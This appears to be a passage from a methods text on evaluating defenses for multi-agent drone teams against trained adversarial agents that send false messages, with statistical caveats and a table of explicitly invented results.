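If one attack defeats the team only when the target is in the north and another only when it is in the south, the team may still succeed 50 percent of the time against each. An attacker that knows where the target is and picks the right attack reduces the team's success rate to zero.

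This score can exaggerate the damage when episodes involve chance. A team that fails 20 percent of the time without an attack has a 67 percent chance of failing at least once in five independent episodes, so five harmless attacks could appear to do serious damage. The evaluator should use one set of episodes to choose an attack for each situation and new episodes to measure the damage.

The number of training runs also limits how precisely defenses can be compared. Xue and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Yu and colleagues all used five runs with different random starting points (seeds). If success rates typically vary by 10 points between runs, a comparison of two defenses with five runs each has a 95 percent margin of error of about 15 points. Nine runs each would reduce it to about 10. But testing a single defense on ten teams, with four attackers per team for each number of liars (one,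 two or three), requires training 120 attackers.

The following invented results show the percentage of missions that succeed for a team of nine drones. All rows except the last come from a single training run.

| Test | Undefended | Defended | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 86 | The defense costs 4 points |
| Separate team without messages | 60 | 60 | Below 60, messages do more harm than good |
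| Random messages, one liar | 82 | 85 | The defense seems to help slightly |
| Transferred attack, one liar | 58 | 83 | The defense seems almost perfect |
| Retrained attacker, one liar | 45 | 67 | The defense helps, but the team loses 19 points |
| Retrained attackers, two liars | 31 | 56 | The team would do better without messages |
| Retrained attackers, three liars | 22 | 38 | Messages are now a serious liability |
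| Retrained attacker, one liar, ten training runs | 47 ± 6 | 64 ± 7 | The defense clearly helps, but messages may not |

Testing only the transferred attack would show a loss of 3 points, less than a sixth of the loss the retrained attacker causes. The baseline without messages also helps identify a defense that resists attacks only by ignoring every message, since such a defense would score 60 in every row.

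The last row changes the conclusion again. With one liar, the defended team's average could be from 57 to 71 percent, so the evaluator can't tell whether it beats the team without messages. An operator who expects two liars should turn messages off rather than rely on this defense, even though the defense nearly doubles the undefended team's success rate.
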